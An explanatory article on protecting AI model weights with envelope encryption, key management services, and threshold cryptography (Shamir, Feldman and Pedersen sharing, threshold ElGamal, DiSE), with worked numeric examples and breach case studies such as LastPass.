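# Threshold cryptography and multi-party key custody for AI model weights

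## What does encrypting model weights protect, and who holds the keys?

Threshold cryptography lets a group share control of a secret key so that any k of its n members can use the key together, but fewer than k cannot. Multi-party key custody is the wider practice of requiring several people or devices to act before anyone can use a key, whether mathematics, hardware or written procedure enforces the rule. Cryptocurrency firms and the operators of the internet's naming system guard some of their keys this way, and an AI developer can do the same with the key that decrypts a model's weights.

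### Weights as files

Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) uses the word for all of a model's learnable parameters. During training, software periodically saves the weights in a checkpoint, often with the optimizer state, the running statistics that the training algorithm needs to resume. A checkpoint is a set of ordinary files, which total terabytes for the largest models. Anyone who can read the files can copy them, and the copy works as well as the original.

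Such a theft is a complete loss because the weights contain the result of nearly everything the developer paid for. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To run the model, a thief who has the files needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers). RAND put the computing cost in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and noted that a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. The developer cannot monitor or restrict use of the stolen copy.

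A developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. RAND counts at least one leading model, and perhaps two, that had permanently leaked by 2024, citing press reports about a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. Once one copy becomes public, securing the others has no value.

Model weights are easier to locate than research know-how, which spreads through code, documents, conversations and memory (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*). A developer can keep weights on a few secured servers and encrypt them there.

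### At rest, in transit and in use

Data is at rest when it is stored on a disk or in the cloud, in transit when it crosses a network, and in use when it is in a processor's memory during a computation. Encryption with a stored key protects weights at rest, and the files stay encrypted while a machine copies them elsewhere. Network protocols such as TLS add another layer of encryption in transit, using short-lived keys that the two ends agree on for each connection.

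Neither layer protects weights in use, because a GPU needs the decrypted weights to multiply them by the model's inputs. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, treats full decryption as a requirement for running a model. It describes homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, as not yet usable at the necessary scale and speed.

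### Envelope encryption, from checkpoint to GPU

Developers commonly encrypt large files in two layers, a method called envelope encryption. A data key D encrypts the weights W, and a key-encryption key K encrypts, or "wraps", the data key. Storage holds the encrypted weights, E_D(W), and the wrapped data key, E_K(D). To read the weights, someone must use K to recover D, and then D to recover W. With the widely used AES-256 cipher, D is 32 bytes long whatever the size of W, so joint custody applies to only a few dozen bytes.

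K normally stays inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and uses them without revealing them. A key management service (KMS) is software that receives requests over the network, checks whether the caller has permission, and passes approved requests to the HSM. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) sell these services.

Before saving a checkpoint, a training job requests a new data key from the KMS. As AWS's *Generate data keys* describes, the service can return a plaintext copy for immediate use and an encrypted copy to keep. The job gathers the weights from GPU memory into the main memory of its host machines, encrypts them with the plaintext key, writes the result to storage and erases the plaintext key. It can store the encrypted copy next to the files, since that copy is useless without K. AWS's *About data encryption* notes that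 the owner can change K by re-encrypting only the data keys, without re-encrypting the bulk data.

To load the model, a serving machine fetches the encrypted files and the wrapped data key, then sends the wrapped key to the KMS. The KMS checks the caller's permission, the HSM unwraps the key, and the KMS returns the unwrapped key over an encrypted connection. The machine decrypts the files and copies the weights to its GPUs. The table marks where keys or weights are unencrypted along the way.

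| Stage | Keys in the clear | Weights in the clear |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the data key | K and D inside the HSM, then D in the training job's memory | GPU memory |
| Writing the checkpoint | D in host memory | GPU and host memory, plus any unencrypted temporary file |
| Storage | K inside the HSM only | Nowhere |
| Unwrapping for loading | K and D inside the HSM, then D in the serving machine's memory | Nowhere |
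| Loading | D in host memory | Host memory, GPU memory, and the link between them unless the hardware encrypts it |
| Serving | None outside the HSM, if the machine has erased D | GPU memory, for as long as the model runs |

Encryption protects model weights mainly in storage, and even there it has two gaps. First, an unencrypted copy left over from training defeats the scheme, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise destroying such copies once the encrypted version exists. Second, a thief who takes the encrypted files can decrypt them if the key leaks, even years later. The owner can't prevent this by changing the key on the files still in storage.

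While weights are in use, the main defence is a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area whose memory even the machine's operating system cannot read if the hardware works as intended. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how a KMS can use it. The isolated program creates a short-lived key pair and includes the public key in the attestation. The KMS verifies the signature and the software's fingerprint, unwraps the data key, and encrypts it to that public key, so only the isolated program can read it. A service that makes this check before sending a key is called a key broker. With some GPUs, including NVIDIA's H100, the isolation also covers the GPU.

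NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the threats this arrangement stops, including a host administrator who reads memory and an attacker who copies unencrypted weights from a disk. It also lists the threats that remain, including vulnerable software inside the protected area, physical attack, and a compromised administrator of the key-release service.

### The account that can call "decrypt"

That administrator is the central problem of key custody. Under a KMS, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe, a person no longer needs to know the key to decrypt. They need authorisation in the service's policy, so anyone who can edit the policy can in effect decrypt, even if it doesn't name them. Suppose an attacker takes over the administrator account of a developer whose models are stored in AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, looks up which KMS key protects them, edits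 the policy to give themselves permission, and calls "decrypt". The attacker then has the weights, even though the cipher is unbroken and the HSM has worked as designed.

The developer can move the key out of the cloud provider's key management service (KMS). AWS's *Data protection in Amazon Key Management Service* describes two alternatives to generating keys in the service: hardware security modules (HSMs) in Amazon's cloud that the customer controls, and a key manager outside Amazon, such as an HSM in the customer's own data centre. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a provider running its own KMS is technically able to decrypt the weights. The developer can avoid this by running a KMS on its own machines, but must then build and secure it. The KMS can also run inside a trusted execution environment, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. For especially risky models,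 Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the KMS offline until someone needs to load the weights. These options change who administers the key, but a single administrator may still be able to release it.

A 2022 breach at the password manager LastPass shows the same weakness, with a customer database instead of a model. According to the *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), LastPass kept encrypted backups in AWS storage, and opening them required both an AWS access key and a storage key. LastPass kept the storage key, in encrypted form, in a source code repository. Four senior employees each kept the key that decrypted it in the password vault of their company-issued LastPass account.

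In August 2022 an intruder used a LastPass developer's laptop to copy 14 code repositories and an encrypted storage key. LastPass believed the storage key was still safe because the key to decrypt it was kept elsewhere. But an intruder had also used a known flaw in the Plex media software to break into the home computer of one of the four engineers with access to the decryption key, and recorded the engineer's master password with a keylogger. The engineer's vault contained the decryption key and the AWS access key, which were all the intruder still needed. The breach exposed personal data of about 1.6 million UK customers, and the regulator fined LastPass £1.2 million.

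LastPass had encrypted the data, wrapped the key and stored the credentials separately. But any one of the four holders could decrypt the data alone, so each added holder in this 1-of-4 arrangement gave an attacker another target. Requiring two of the four would have forced the intruder to compromise a second engineer. The passwords that customers had stored had a further layer of encryption under master passwords that LastPass never held, and the ICO (2025) found no evidence that the intruder decrypted them.

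### Threats that joint custody addresses

Joint custody is a defence against an attacker who controls one person, one account or one machine. That covers several kinds of attack:

- A rogue insider with decryption rights can copy a model alone. Under joint custody the insider has to recruit a colleague, who may report the attempt.
- A thief may steal a credential. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other firms, disclosed in early October 2026 that someone had misused its internal credentials to enter customer accounts. For a limited set of accounts the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).
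- Someone may threaten or bribe an employee. That yields one approval or one key share, and the employee can truthfully answer that it is not enough.
- An attacker may compromise a device or a supplier. Later in October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines, and used it to reach those machines and run their own workload, as reported by Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*.

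Joint custody would have helped Fireworks's customers only if their models had been encrypted with keys that the stolen credentials could not use alone. Joint custody also depends on the key holders being independent, because three key shares in three accounts at the same cloud provider give little protection against a breach of that provider.

Requiring more people increases the risk of losing access to the key-encryption key, which would make the weights unreadable even to their owner. A k-of-n threshold with k smaller than n lets the owner tolerate some absent holders or lost shares.

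### Four kinds of joint control

Descriptions of "multi-party" control often run together four arrangements that fail in different ways.

In the simplest arrangement, one whole key exists and a program counts approvals before using it. In April 2026 AWS added such a check to its payment cryptography service, requiring two or more people to approve the import of a root certificate, which determines what other certificates a system will trust, even when the requester already has permission (AWS, 2026). AWS also offers quorum approval on its cloud HSMs for unwrapping with a particular key, the operation that opens a checkpoint. Someone who can change the counting program's rules, or reach the key by another route, needs no approvals. A count inside the HSM that holds the key is therefore harder to evade than one in a cloud account's settings.

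Another arrangement gives each holder a complete key of their own. In a multisignature scheme, an action is valid only when enough of those keys have signed it. This suits cryptocurrency payments because the computers on the network check the signatures before accepting a payment. An encrypted file has no such check, so some machine must hold the decryption key and verify the signatures, which again amounts to software counting approvals. To make decryption itself depend on separate keys, the owner can wrap the data key D in nested layers. If Alice has key A and Bob has key B, then E_B(E_A(D)) opens only when both act. Nesting becomes clumsy for larger groups because a rule of any three out of five needs ten nested envelopes, one for each possible trio. Software can also wrap the same data key separately under several keys, as AWS documents for its database encryption software. This is useful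 for backup but weakens control, since any one of the keys then opens the data.

Secret sharing splits a key into shares so that any k of them can rebuild it, but fewer than k do not reveal it. If the original was erased after the split, no whole key exists between uses, and an administrator cannot get it by editing an access policy. The key is most vulnerable when it is rebuilt, because it then sits whole in one machine's memory, and anyone who controls that machine can keep a copy.

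Threshold decryption never assembles the private key. Each holder computes a partial result with their own share, and a machine combines the partial results into the decrypted output. When the private key serves as the key-encryption key, that output is the data key, unencrypted, on the machine that is about to load the weights. An intruder on that machine can still take the data key and every file it encrypts, but does not gain the ability to unwrap the data keys of other checkpoints.

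## How can a key be split so that no single holder learns anything?

The simplest way to share a key requires every holder to take part in recovering it. It uses XOR, an operation on two bits that returns 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. To split a key between Alice and Bob, a machine generates a random string of bits as long as the key and gives it to Alice. It then XORs that string with the key and gives the result to Bob. If the key is 1011 and Alice's string is 0110, Bob gets 1101, and XORing the two shares gives 1011 again.

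Neither share alone reveals anything about the key. Alice's string is random, and Bob's 1101 fits all sixteen four-bit keys equally well, because each key corresponds to exactly one possible string for Alice. With n holders, the machine hands out n − 1 random strings and computes the last share by XORing the key with all of them. Chaum's *How to Keep a Secret Alive* traces the idea to a 1970 IBM report by Horst Feistel.

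XOR splitting requires every share, so if one of five holders loses theirs, the other four can recover nothing. *On Secret Sharing Systems* (Karnin, Greene and Hellman, 1983) contrasts this with putting a full copy of the key in each of several safe deposit boxes. The owner can then lose all but one of the copies and still recover the key, but a thief needs to open only one box, just as an attacker needed only one of the four key holders at LastPass.

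Rules between these extremes are hard to build from ordinary locks and keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. For every group of five, there must be a lock that none of them can open. There are 462 such groups, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

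### Shamir's scheme

Shamir's solution gives each holder one number. It relies on a fact from school algebra: two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree at most k − 1. The dealer, meaning the person or machine that has the key, hides the key in a polynomial and gives each holder one point on it:

1. The dealer treats the key as a number s and picks a prime p larger than both s and the number of holders n. All arithmetic is modulo p, so only the remainder after division by p counts.
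2. The dealer picks k − 1 random numbers a₁, a₂, …, each anywhere from 0 to p − 1, and forms f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … with x^(k−1) as the highest power.
3. The dealer gives holder number i the share f(i), then erases the polynomial and the key.

The key is f(0), the value of the polynomial at zero. Any k holders can find it by Lagrange interpolation, which multiplies each share by a coefficient and adds the results:

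s = λ₁f(i₁) + λ₂f(i₂) + … + λₖf(iₖ) modulo p

The coefficient for holder i is the product of j/(j − i) over every other holder j who is taking part. It depends only on which holders are taking part, so anyone can compute it without seeing a share. Dividing by a number modulo a prime means multiplying by its inverse. Modulo 11, for example, the inverse of 2 is 6, because 2 × 6 = 12, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 11.

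Suppose the key is 7, any two of three holders should be able to rebuild it, and p is 11, so all arithmetic is modulo 11. The dealer draws the random number 3 and forms f(x) = 7 + 3x. The shares are f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 ≡ 2 and f(3) = 16 ≡ 5. Holders 1 and 3 then rebuild the key. Holder 1's coefficient is 3/(3 − 1) ≡ 3 × 6 = 18 ≡ 7. Holder 3's is 1/(1 − 3) ≡ 1/9 ≡ 5, since 9 × 5 = 45 ≡ 1. They multiply each share by its coefficient and add the results, which gives 7 × 10 + 5 × 5 = 95 ≡ 7, the original key.

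Holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. A key of 0 would mean a slope of 10, a key of 1 would mean a slope of 9, and so on through all eleven possible keys. Each key goes with exactly one slope, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any slope, so the share gives holder 1 no evidence for one key over another. The dealer must allow a slope of zero, because otherwise holder 1 could rule out a key of 10.

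The general proof has the same form. Suppose an attacker has k − 1 shares. For every candidate key from 0 to p − 1, exactly one polynomial of degree at most k − 1 passes through those shares and equals the candidate at zero. The dealer was equally likely to choose any of these p polynomials, so the attacker knows no more about the key than before. The proof doesn't limit the attacker's computing power, so faster computers, including quantum computers, don't weaken it. The proof needs modular arithmetic. With ordinary addition and no negative numbers, holder 1 could infer from a share of 10 that the key is at most 10.

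Real keys are longer, but the method is the same. Shamir suggests cutting a long secret into blocks and sharing each block separately. The blocks can be single bytes if the arithmetic uses a finite field of 256 elements, a number system in which the usual rules of addition, multiplication and division hold, as they do modulo a prime. This field allows up to 255 holders. Each holder of a 32-byte AES-256 key then gets a 32-byte share, plus a label with the holder's number. One person can also hold several shares. In Shamir's example, any three shares are enough to sign a company's cheques. An executive has one share, a vice-president two and the president three, so the president can sign alone.

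George Blakley independently published another threshold scheme in 1979, based on geometry. For a threshold of three, the secret is a point in space and each share is a plane through it. Any two planes meet in a line, so two holders learn only that the secret lies somewhere on that line, and a third plane is needed to fix the point. Blakley's shares are larger than Shamir's, and TU Berlin's *Blakley's Scheme and Alternative Constructions* describes the scheme as rare in production, where Shamir's dominates. Chaum had described a more cumbersome threshold method in a technical report in February 1979, a few months before Blakley or Shamir published.

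### Why cutting up the digits fails

A developer might instead cut a 256-bit key into four 64-bit pieces and give one to each of four people. Each piece reveals a quarter of the key, so this is weaker than a true 4-of-4 scheme, even though nobody can read off the key without all four pieces. Three people who pool theirs have only 64 bits left to guess, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs, each testing a billion keys a second, would try them all in about three weeks, and a large AI developer's own staff may have access to such a cluster. If the developer had split the key by XOR, the same three people would still have to search all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys.

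Some published methods, called ramp schemes, accept a milder form of this leak in return for shorter shares. Krawczyk objects in *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993) that an attacker with far fewer shares than the threshold can rule out particular values of the secret. Although the size of the leak is easy to measure, its usefulness to an attacker is not.

### The dealer and the moment of rebuilding

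Shamir's proof applies to people who have only shares. The dealer has the whole key, and the scheme cannot ensure that the dealer erases it. If the dealer is an ordinary laptop, malware or the engineer running it can keep a copy and later decrypt the weights without any holder's help. The dealer also needs unpredictable random numbers, because anyone who could predict the slope of 3 in the example above would need only one share to find the key. Finally, the dealer must deliver each share privately, since an eavesdropper who collects k of them can compute the key.

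An organisation can reduce this risk by using a hardware security module as the dealer, or by having witnesses watch the dealing. It can also do without a dealer by using distributed key generation, in which each holder deals shares of a random number. The key is the sum of those numbers, which nobody ever computes.

The key is exposed again when holders rebuild it. In Shamir's cheque-signing example, a machine reads three executives' cards, makes a temporary copy of the signing key, and destroys it after use. Shamir says the machine needs no protection against inspection because it contains no secret information, but this is true only between signatures. *Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019), a bulletin from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the same distinction, describing secret sharing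 as protection for a secret at rest, while nobody needs to use it.

How much an attacker gains from one compromised rebuild depends on which key the holders share. Krawczyk points out that agencies that together rebuild an escrowed key can open every message encrypted with it, past and future. Likewise, if holders share a key-encryption key for model weights, one rebuild exposes the data key of every checkpoint wrapped under it. Sharing each checkpoint's data key separately limits the exposure to one checkpoint, but gives the holders many more shares to look after.

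### False shares

The plain scheme doesn't stop a holder from submitting a wrong number. If holder 3 in the example submits 6 instead of 5, the calculation becomes 7 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 100, which is 1 modulo 11, so the group rebuilds the key as 1. If the weights are encrypted with a method that detects tampering, decryption fails and everyone knows something went wrong, but not who caused it.

If holder 3 sees the rebuilt key, they can work out the true key while holder 1 is left with a useless one. The false share was too large by 1, and holder 3's coefficient is 5, so the rebuilt key is too large by 5. Holder 3 subtracts 5 from the rebuilt key, 1, to get −4, which is 7 modulo 11, the true key.

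Collecting extra shares can reveal an error. If all three holders submit shares and one is false, the points no longer lie on a line, but any two of them do, so nobody can tell which share is wrong. The dealer could sign each share when handing it out so that a holder could not alter it unnoticed. But Feldman (1987) observes in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* that a faulty dealer can sign bad shares too. Different groups of holders might then rebuild different keys, and a developer might discover this only when trying to open a backup years later.

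Feldman's verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check a share without seeing anyone else's. It uses a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. Given a number g and an exponent a, a computer can quickly find gᵃ modulo a large prime P. Going back from gᵃ to a means solving the discrete logarithm problem, and for a well-chosen P with hundreds of digits, no known method for ordinary computers can do so in a practical time. The dealer picks g so that its powers repeat every p steps, which makes arithmetic in the exponents work modulo p, as Shamir's scheme requires. The dealer then publishes a commitment to the key, C₀ = gˢ, and one to each random coefficient, C₁ = g^a₁, C₂ = g^a₂ and so on. Holder i accepts the share f(i) if

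g^f(i) = C₀ × C₁^i × C₂^(i²) × … × Cₖ₋₁^(i^(k−1)) modulo P

Multiplying powers of g adds their exponents, so the right-hand side is g raised to the polynomial's value at i.

In the example, the dealer can use P = 23 and g = 2, whose powers modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps. The dealer publishes C₀ = 2⁷ = 13 and C₁ = 2³ = 8, both modulo 23. Holder 3 computes 13 × 8³, which is 9 modulo 23, and compares it with 2⁵ = 32, which is also 9, so the share of 5 passes. The false share of 6 fails because 2⁶ = 64, which is 18 modulo 23. Holders can run this check when they receive their shares, to catch a faulty dealer, and again when they rebuild the key, to catch any holder who submits a false share.

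The check works only if all the holders have the same commitments. Chen and Lindell of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, in *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority* (2024), have the holders send each other the values they received and stop if any differ. Chen and Lindell also discuss a known drawback of Feldman's scheme, that C₀ is public and depends on the key. With numbers as small as those above, anyone can try all eleven exponents and find that 13 is 2⁷. With a long random key, the secret is only as safe as the discrete logarithm problem is hard. When the secret is the private half of a public-key pair, publishing C₀ reveals nothing new, because C₀ is the public key.

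Pedersen (1992), in *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing*, removes the leak by mixing in a second random polynomial. Everyone agrees on another number h, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g it is. The dealer makes a polynomial t(x) with random coefficients b₀, b₁ and so on, gives holder i both f(i) and t(i), and publishes the commitments E₀ = gˢ × h^b₀, E₁ = g^a₁ × h^b₁ and so on. The check becomes

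g^f(i) × h^t(i) = E₀ × E₁^i × E₂^(i²) × … × Eₖ₋₁^(i^(k−1)) modulo P

For every possible key, exactly one value of b₀ would give the same E₀, so even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't learn anything about the key from the published numbers. However, each holder must store two numbers instead of one, and a dealer who could work out which power of g equals h could hand out inconsistent shares that pass the check. In Feldman's scheme, even a dealer with unlimited computing power can't do that.

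Pedersen proves that no scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can give both guarantees. If even a dealer with unlimited computing power could not produce an inconsistent share, then any number that passed the missing holder's check would be consistent with the other shares. A group of k − 1 holders with unlimited computing power could search for such a number, combine it with their own shares and recover the key.

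For a symmetric key that protects model weights, Pedersen's version looks like the better fit. Current systems usually run Feldman's check using elliptic-curve cryptography, which NIST (2026) classes as vulnerable to quantum computers. Someone who saved Feldman's commitments today could use a future quantum computer to recover the key, and the weights might still be worth stealing. A dealer who wanted to cheat under Pedersen's version would need such a computer at the time of dealing.

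Neither check shows that the shared number is the key that encrypts the weights. A dealer could correctly share an unrelated number, and every share would pass. The owner can detect this only by rebuilding the number and trying to decrypt something with it.

Standards for verifiable sharing are still at an early stage. The mechanisms in the ISO/IEC standard, *Information technology — Security techniques — Secret sharing*, do not include verification. In January 2026 NIST invited researchers to submit threshold schemes and supporting tools, including proofs that a dealer has shared a secret correctly. Baghery (2026) announced one planned entry, a framework for verifiable secret sharing called PiVer. NIST was still hearing previews of submissions in October.

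### Sharing the key or sharing the weights

A developer could skip encryption and apply Shamir's scheme directly to the weights, block by block. Each share of a 2 TB file would also be 2 TB, so under a 3-of-5 rule the five holders would store 10 TB in total. The dealer would need two random numbers for each block, or 4 TB in all. To restore the file, three holders would have to send a total of 6 TB, which would take 80 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

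Karnin and colleagues proved that no scheme with the same perfect secrecy can use smaller shares. Since two shares reveal nothing about the file and adding a third recovers all of it, the third must supply as much information as the whole file contains.

Krawczyk's method avoids this limit by keeping the file secret only from attackers who can't break the cipher. The dealer encrypts the file with a random key, then splits the encrypted file into five fragments, any three of which can restore it. The fragments are computed from polynomials, as in Shamir's scheme, but all three coefficients are pieces of the encrypted file instead of one secret and two random values. Each fragment is therefore only a third of the encrypted file's size. The fragments don't need to hide anything because the file is already encrypted. The dealer then splits the 32-byte key with Shamir's scheme and gives each holder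 one fragment and one key share.

The table compares the options for a 2 TB file under a 3-of-5 rule. The last row is the envelope arrangement, in which the encrypted file stays in ordinary storage and the holders have only key shares.

| Method | Each holder keeps | Total stored | Data read to restore the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir shares of the weights | 2 TB | 10 TB | 6 TB |
| Krawczyk's method | 0.67 TB and 32 bytes | 3.33 TB | 2 TB and 96 bytes |
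| Shamir shares of the key only | 32 bytes | 2 TB and 160 bytes | 2 TB and 96 bytes |

Giving up perfect secrecy matters little in practice. Krawczyk notes that most real systems lose it anyway, because they encrypt shares for delivery or use a pseudorandom generator to make them. Security follows because two holders have at most the encrypted file and two key shares, which reveal nothing about the key, so they would have to break the cipher to learn anything about the file.

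Krawczyk also sketched a version that tolerates tampered shares, without a formal proof. Bellare and Rogaway found in *Robust Computational Secret Sharing and a Unified Account of Classical Secret-Sharing Goals* (2007) that this version could fail if the cipher met only Krawczyk's security condition. They proved it secure, in an idealised model of hash functions, for ciphers that also prevent an attacker from recovering the key, as practical ciphers do. By then, companies such as Cleversafe were selling storage systems based on the same idea.

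Krawczyk's method makes the encrypted file harder to steal than splitting only the key does. A thief who breaks into one site gets a third of the data, so a later leak of the key does not expose the whole model. But every machine that loads the model must fetch fragments from three sites and reassemble them. That is acceptable for an archive that several organisations keep and rarely open. For a model that a developer reloads onto thousands of GPUs, it is simpler to keep the encrypted file near the machines and split only the 32-byte key.

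## How can several holders decrypt without ever assembling the key?

In threshold decryption, each holder applies their share of the key to the ciphertext. Holders never hand over their shares, so no machine has a rebuilt key to copy.

In *Threshold Cryptosystems* (1989), Yvo Desmedt and Yair Frankel described a practical way to decrypt without assembling the key, by applying secret sharing to ElGamal encryption. ElGamal is a public-key scheme, so anyone can encrypt with the public key, but decrypting requires the matching private key. For model weights, the private key serves as the key-encryption key, and the message is the data key that decrypts a checkpoint.

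### Threshold ElGamal step by step

ElGamal relies on the same one-way calculation as Feldman's check on shares, raising a number g to a power modulo a large prime P. The private key is a number s, which Shamir's scheme splits among the holders, and the public key is h = gˢ modulo P.

1. The training machine picks a random number r and computes c = gʳ and z = hʳ. It hashes z into a one-time symmetric key and encrypts the data key with it. It then stores c with the encrypted data key, and erases r and z.
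2. To load the checkpoint, a serving machine sends c to k of the holders.
3. Holder i raises c to the power of their share and returns the partial decryption dᵢ = c^f(i).
4. The serving machine raises each dᵢ to that holder's Lagrange coefficient, the multiplier from Shamir's scheme, and multiplies the results together. The product is z, which gives the machine the one-time key and then the data key.

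The last step works because multiplying powers of c adds their exponents. The exponents are the shares times their coefficients, which add up to s, so the product is cˢ. That equals hʳ because both are g raised to r times s. The weighted shares add up to the private key only in the exponent, where nobody can read it.

The earlier example had a key of 7 and shares of 10, 2 and 5, with P = 23. This example uses g = 4, whose powers repeat every 11 steps, like those of the 2 used before. With all results taken modulo 23, the public key is 4⁷ = 8. If the training machine draws r = 2, it stores c = 4² = 16 and uses z = 8² = 18. Later, holder 1 returns 16¹⁰ = 13 and holder 3 returns 16⁵ = 6. Their coefficients are 7 and 5, so the serving machine computes 13⁷ × 6⁵ = 9 × 2 = 18. It has recovered z without seeing the key or either holder's share.

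With full-sized numbers, an intruder on the serving machine can't use the holders' replies for one checkpoint to decrypt another. The intruder would have to compute a different c raised to the power of the same share, which is a form of the Diffie-Hellman problem. No known method solves that problem in practical time on ordinary computers.

Wrapping a data key requires only the public key, so a training run can save a checkpoint every hour without contacting any holder. Once the training machine erases the data key, it can't reopen its own checkpoint.

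### Proving that a reply is correct

A single false reply spoils the result. To identify who sent it, the serving machine must check each dᵢ without seeing the share used to compute it. Anyone can compute Yᵢ = g^f(i) from Feldman's public commitments, so the holder only has to prove that the same secret exponent turns g into Yᵢ and c into dᵢ. In 1992, David Chaum and Torben Pedersen published a suitable zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing except that the claim is true.

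In the example, holder 3 has the share 5, so Y₃ = 4⁵ = 12 and d₃ = 6. The proof goes as follows:

1. The holder picks a random number, say 4, and publishes A = 4⁴ = 3 and B = 16⁴ = 9.
2. The serving machine sends a random challenge, say 2.
3. The holder answers with 4 + 2 × 5 = 14, which is 3 modulo 11.
4. The machine checks that 4³ equals A × Y₃², which is 18 on both sides, and that 16³ equals B × d₃², which is 2 on both sides.

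If holder 3 had returned 4 instead of 6, the right-hand side of the second check would have been 9 × 4² = 6 instead of 2. A cheating holder can pass only by guessing the challenge before publishing A and B, and the chance of that is 1 in 11 here and negligible with full-sized numbers. The proof reveals nothing about the share because anyone could produce numbers that pass without knowing it, by picking a challenge and an answer first and then computing A and B to match. In practice the holder computes the challenge by hashing the ciphertext, the reply, A and B, and so can send the proof and the reply in one message.

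### Disguised requests

With plain ElGamal, an attacker can trick the holders into revealing the z of a checkpoint they would refuse to open. Suppose that checkpoint has c = 16. The attacker multiplies 16 by 4, which gives 18 modulo 23, and submits 18 as if it belonged to a harmless test model. The holders approve, and their combined result is 8³ = 6 modulo 23. The attacker then divides 6 by the public key, 8, modulo 23 and gets 18, the z of the forbidden checkpoint.

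Cryptographers call this a chosen-ciphertext attack. Victor Shoup and Rosario Gennaro published threshold schemes in 1998 that prevent it. Whoever encrypts must attach a proof, tied to a label, that they know r, and each holder checks the proof before replying. The attacker who multiplied 16 by 4 doesn't know r and so can't produce the proof. A developer can put the checkpoint's name in the label so holders know which model they are about to open.

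### Generating a key that nobody has seen

All this assumes that a dealer who knew s handed out the shares. Pedersen removed the dealer in *A Threshold Cryptosystem without a Trusted Party* (1991). Each holder deals shares of their own random number, using Feldman's commitments so that the others can check what they receive. Each holder then adds up the shares they were dealt to get their share of s. The table shows how three holders could arrive at the shares in the example, with all arithmetic modulo 11.

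| Dealer and polynomial | Piece for holder 1 | Piece for holder 2 | Piece for holder 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holder 1: 2 + 5x | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Holder 2: 4 + x | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Holder 3: 1 + 8x | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Sum, which is the holder's share | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The private key is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, but no holder knows all three numbers. The public key is the product of the published commitments to these numbers, 4² × 4⁴ × 4¹ ≡ 16 × 3 × 4 ≡ 8 (mod 23).

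In 1999 Rosario Gennaro, Stanisław Jarecki, Hugo Krawczyk and Tal Rabin found that a cheating holder could influence the key, because the commitments are public before the group settles whose contributions count. An attacker who controls holder 3 can send someone a bad piece, look at all the commitments, and decide whether to correct the piece or let the group disqualify holder 3. In the example, the attacker can choose between a public key of 8, with holder 3's contribution, and 2, without it. Gennaro and his co-authors showed that an attacker who controls two holders could make the last bit of the public key 0 three-quarters of the time instead of half.

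This bias doesn't reveal the private key, but it breaks security proofs that assume a uniformly random key. In the four researchers' repair, holders first commit to their numbers using Pedersen's version of verifiable sharing, which hides the numbers completely, and the group decides whose contributions will count. The holders publish the values that determine the public key only after these steps. If holder 3 then refuses to continue, holders 1 and 2 use their pieces, 9 and 6, to rebuild holder 3's polynomial, 1 + 8x, and include it anyway, so dropping out no longer changes the key. The repair needs at least k honest holders. A 3-of-5 group can withstand two cheating holders, but a 4-of-5 group can't rebuild a missing contribution if two holders refuse to help.

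Generating a shared RSA key is harder, because the holders must together find large primes that none of them learns. NIST notes that testing and rejecting candidate primes is particularly complex.

### Sharing a symmetric key

Holders can also wrap data keys jointly without public-key cryptography. Shashank Agrawal, Payman Mohassel, Pratyay Mukherjee and Peter Rindal gave a general method in *DiSE* (2018), short for distributed symmetric-key encryption. The holders jointly compute a function F whose outputs look random to anyone without the keys. In a 2-of-3 version, F uses three AES keys, A, B and C. Holder 1 has B and C, holder 2 has A and C, and holder 3 has A and B, so any two holders have all three keys between them, but no single holder does. To compute F(x), two holders encrypt x under each of the three keys and XOR the results.

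To wrap a data key, a machine hashes it together with a random number, sends the hash to two holders, and gets F of the hash back. It stretches that output to the required length, XORs it with the data key and the random number, and stores the result with the hash. To unwrap the data key, a machine sends the stored hash to any two holders and uses their replies to reverse the XOR. It then checks that the recovered data key and random number produce the stored hash, which they won't if a holder sent a false reply.

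Agrawal and colleagues measured up to a million operations a second, or delays under a millisecond, with up to 18 participating parties. But the number of AES keys rises quickly as the group grows. A 3-of-5 group needs ten keys, with six per holder, and a 6-of-11 group needs 462, with 252 per holder, the same numbers as in Shamir's locked cabinet example. DiSE also has a version based on discrete logarithms, in which each holder keeps one share.

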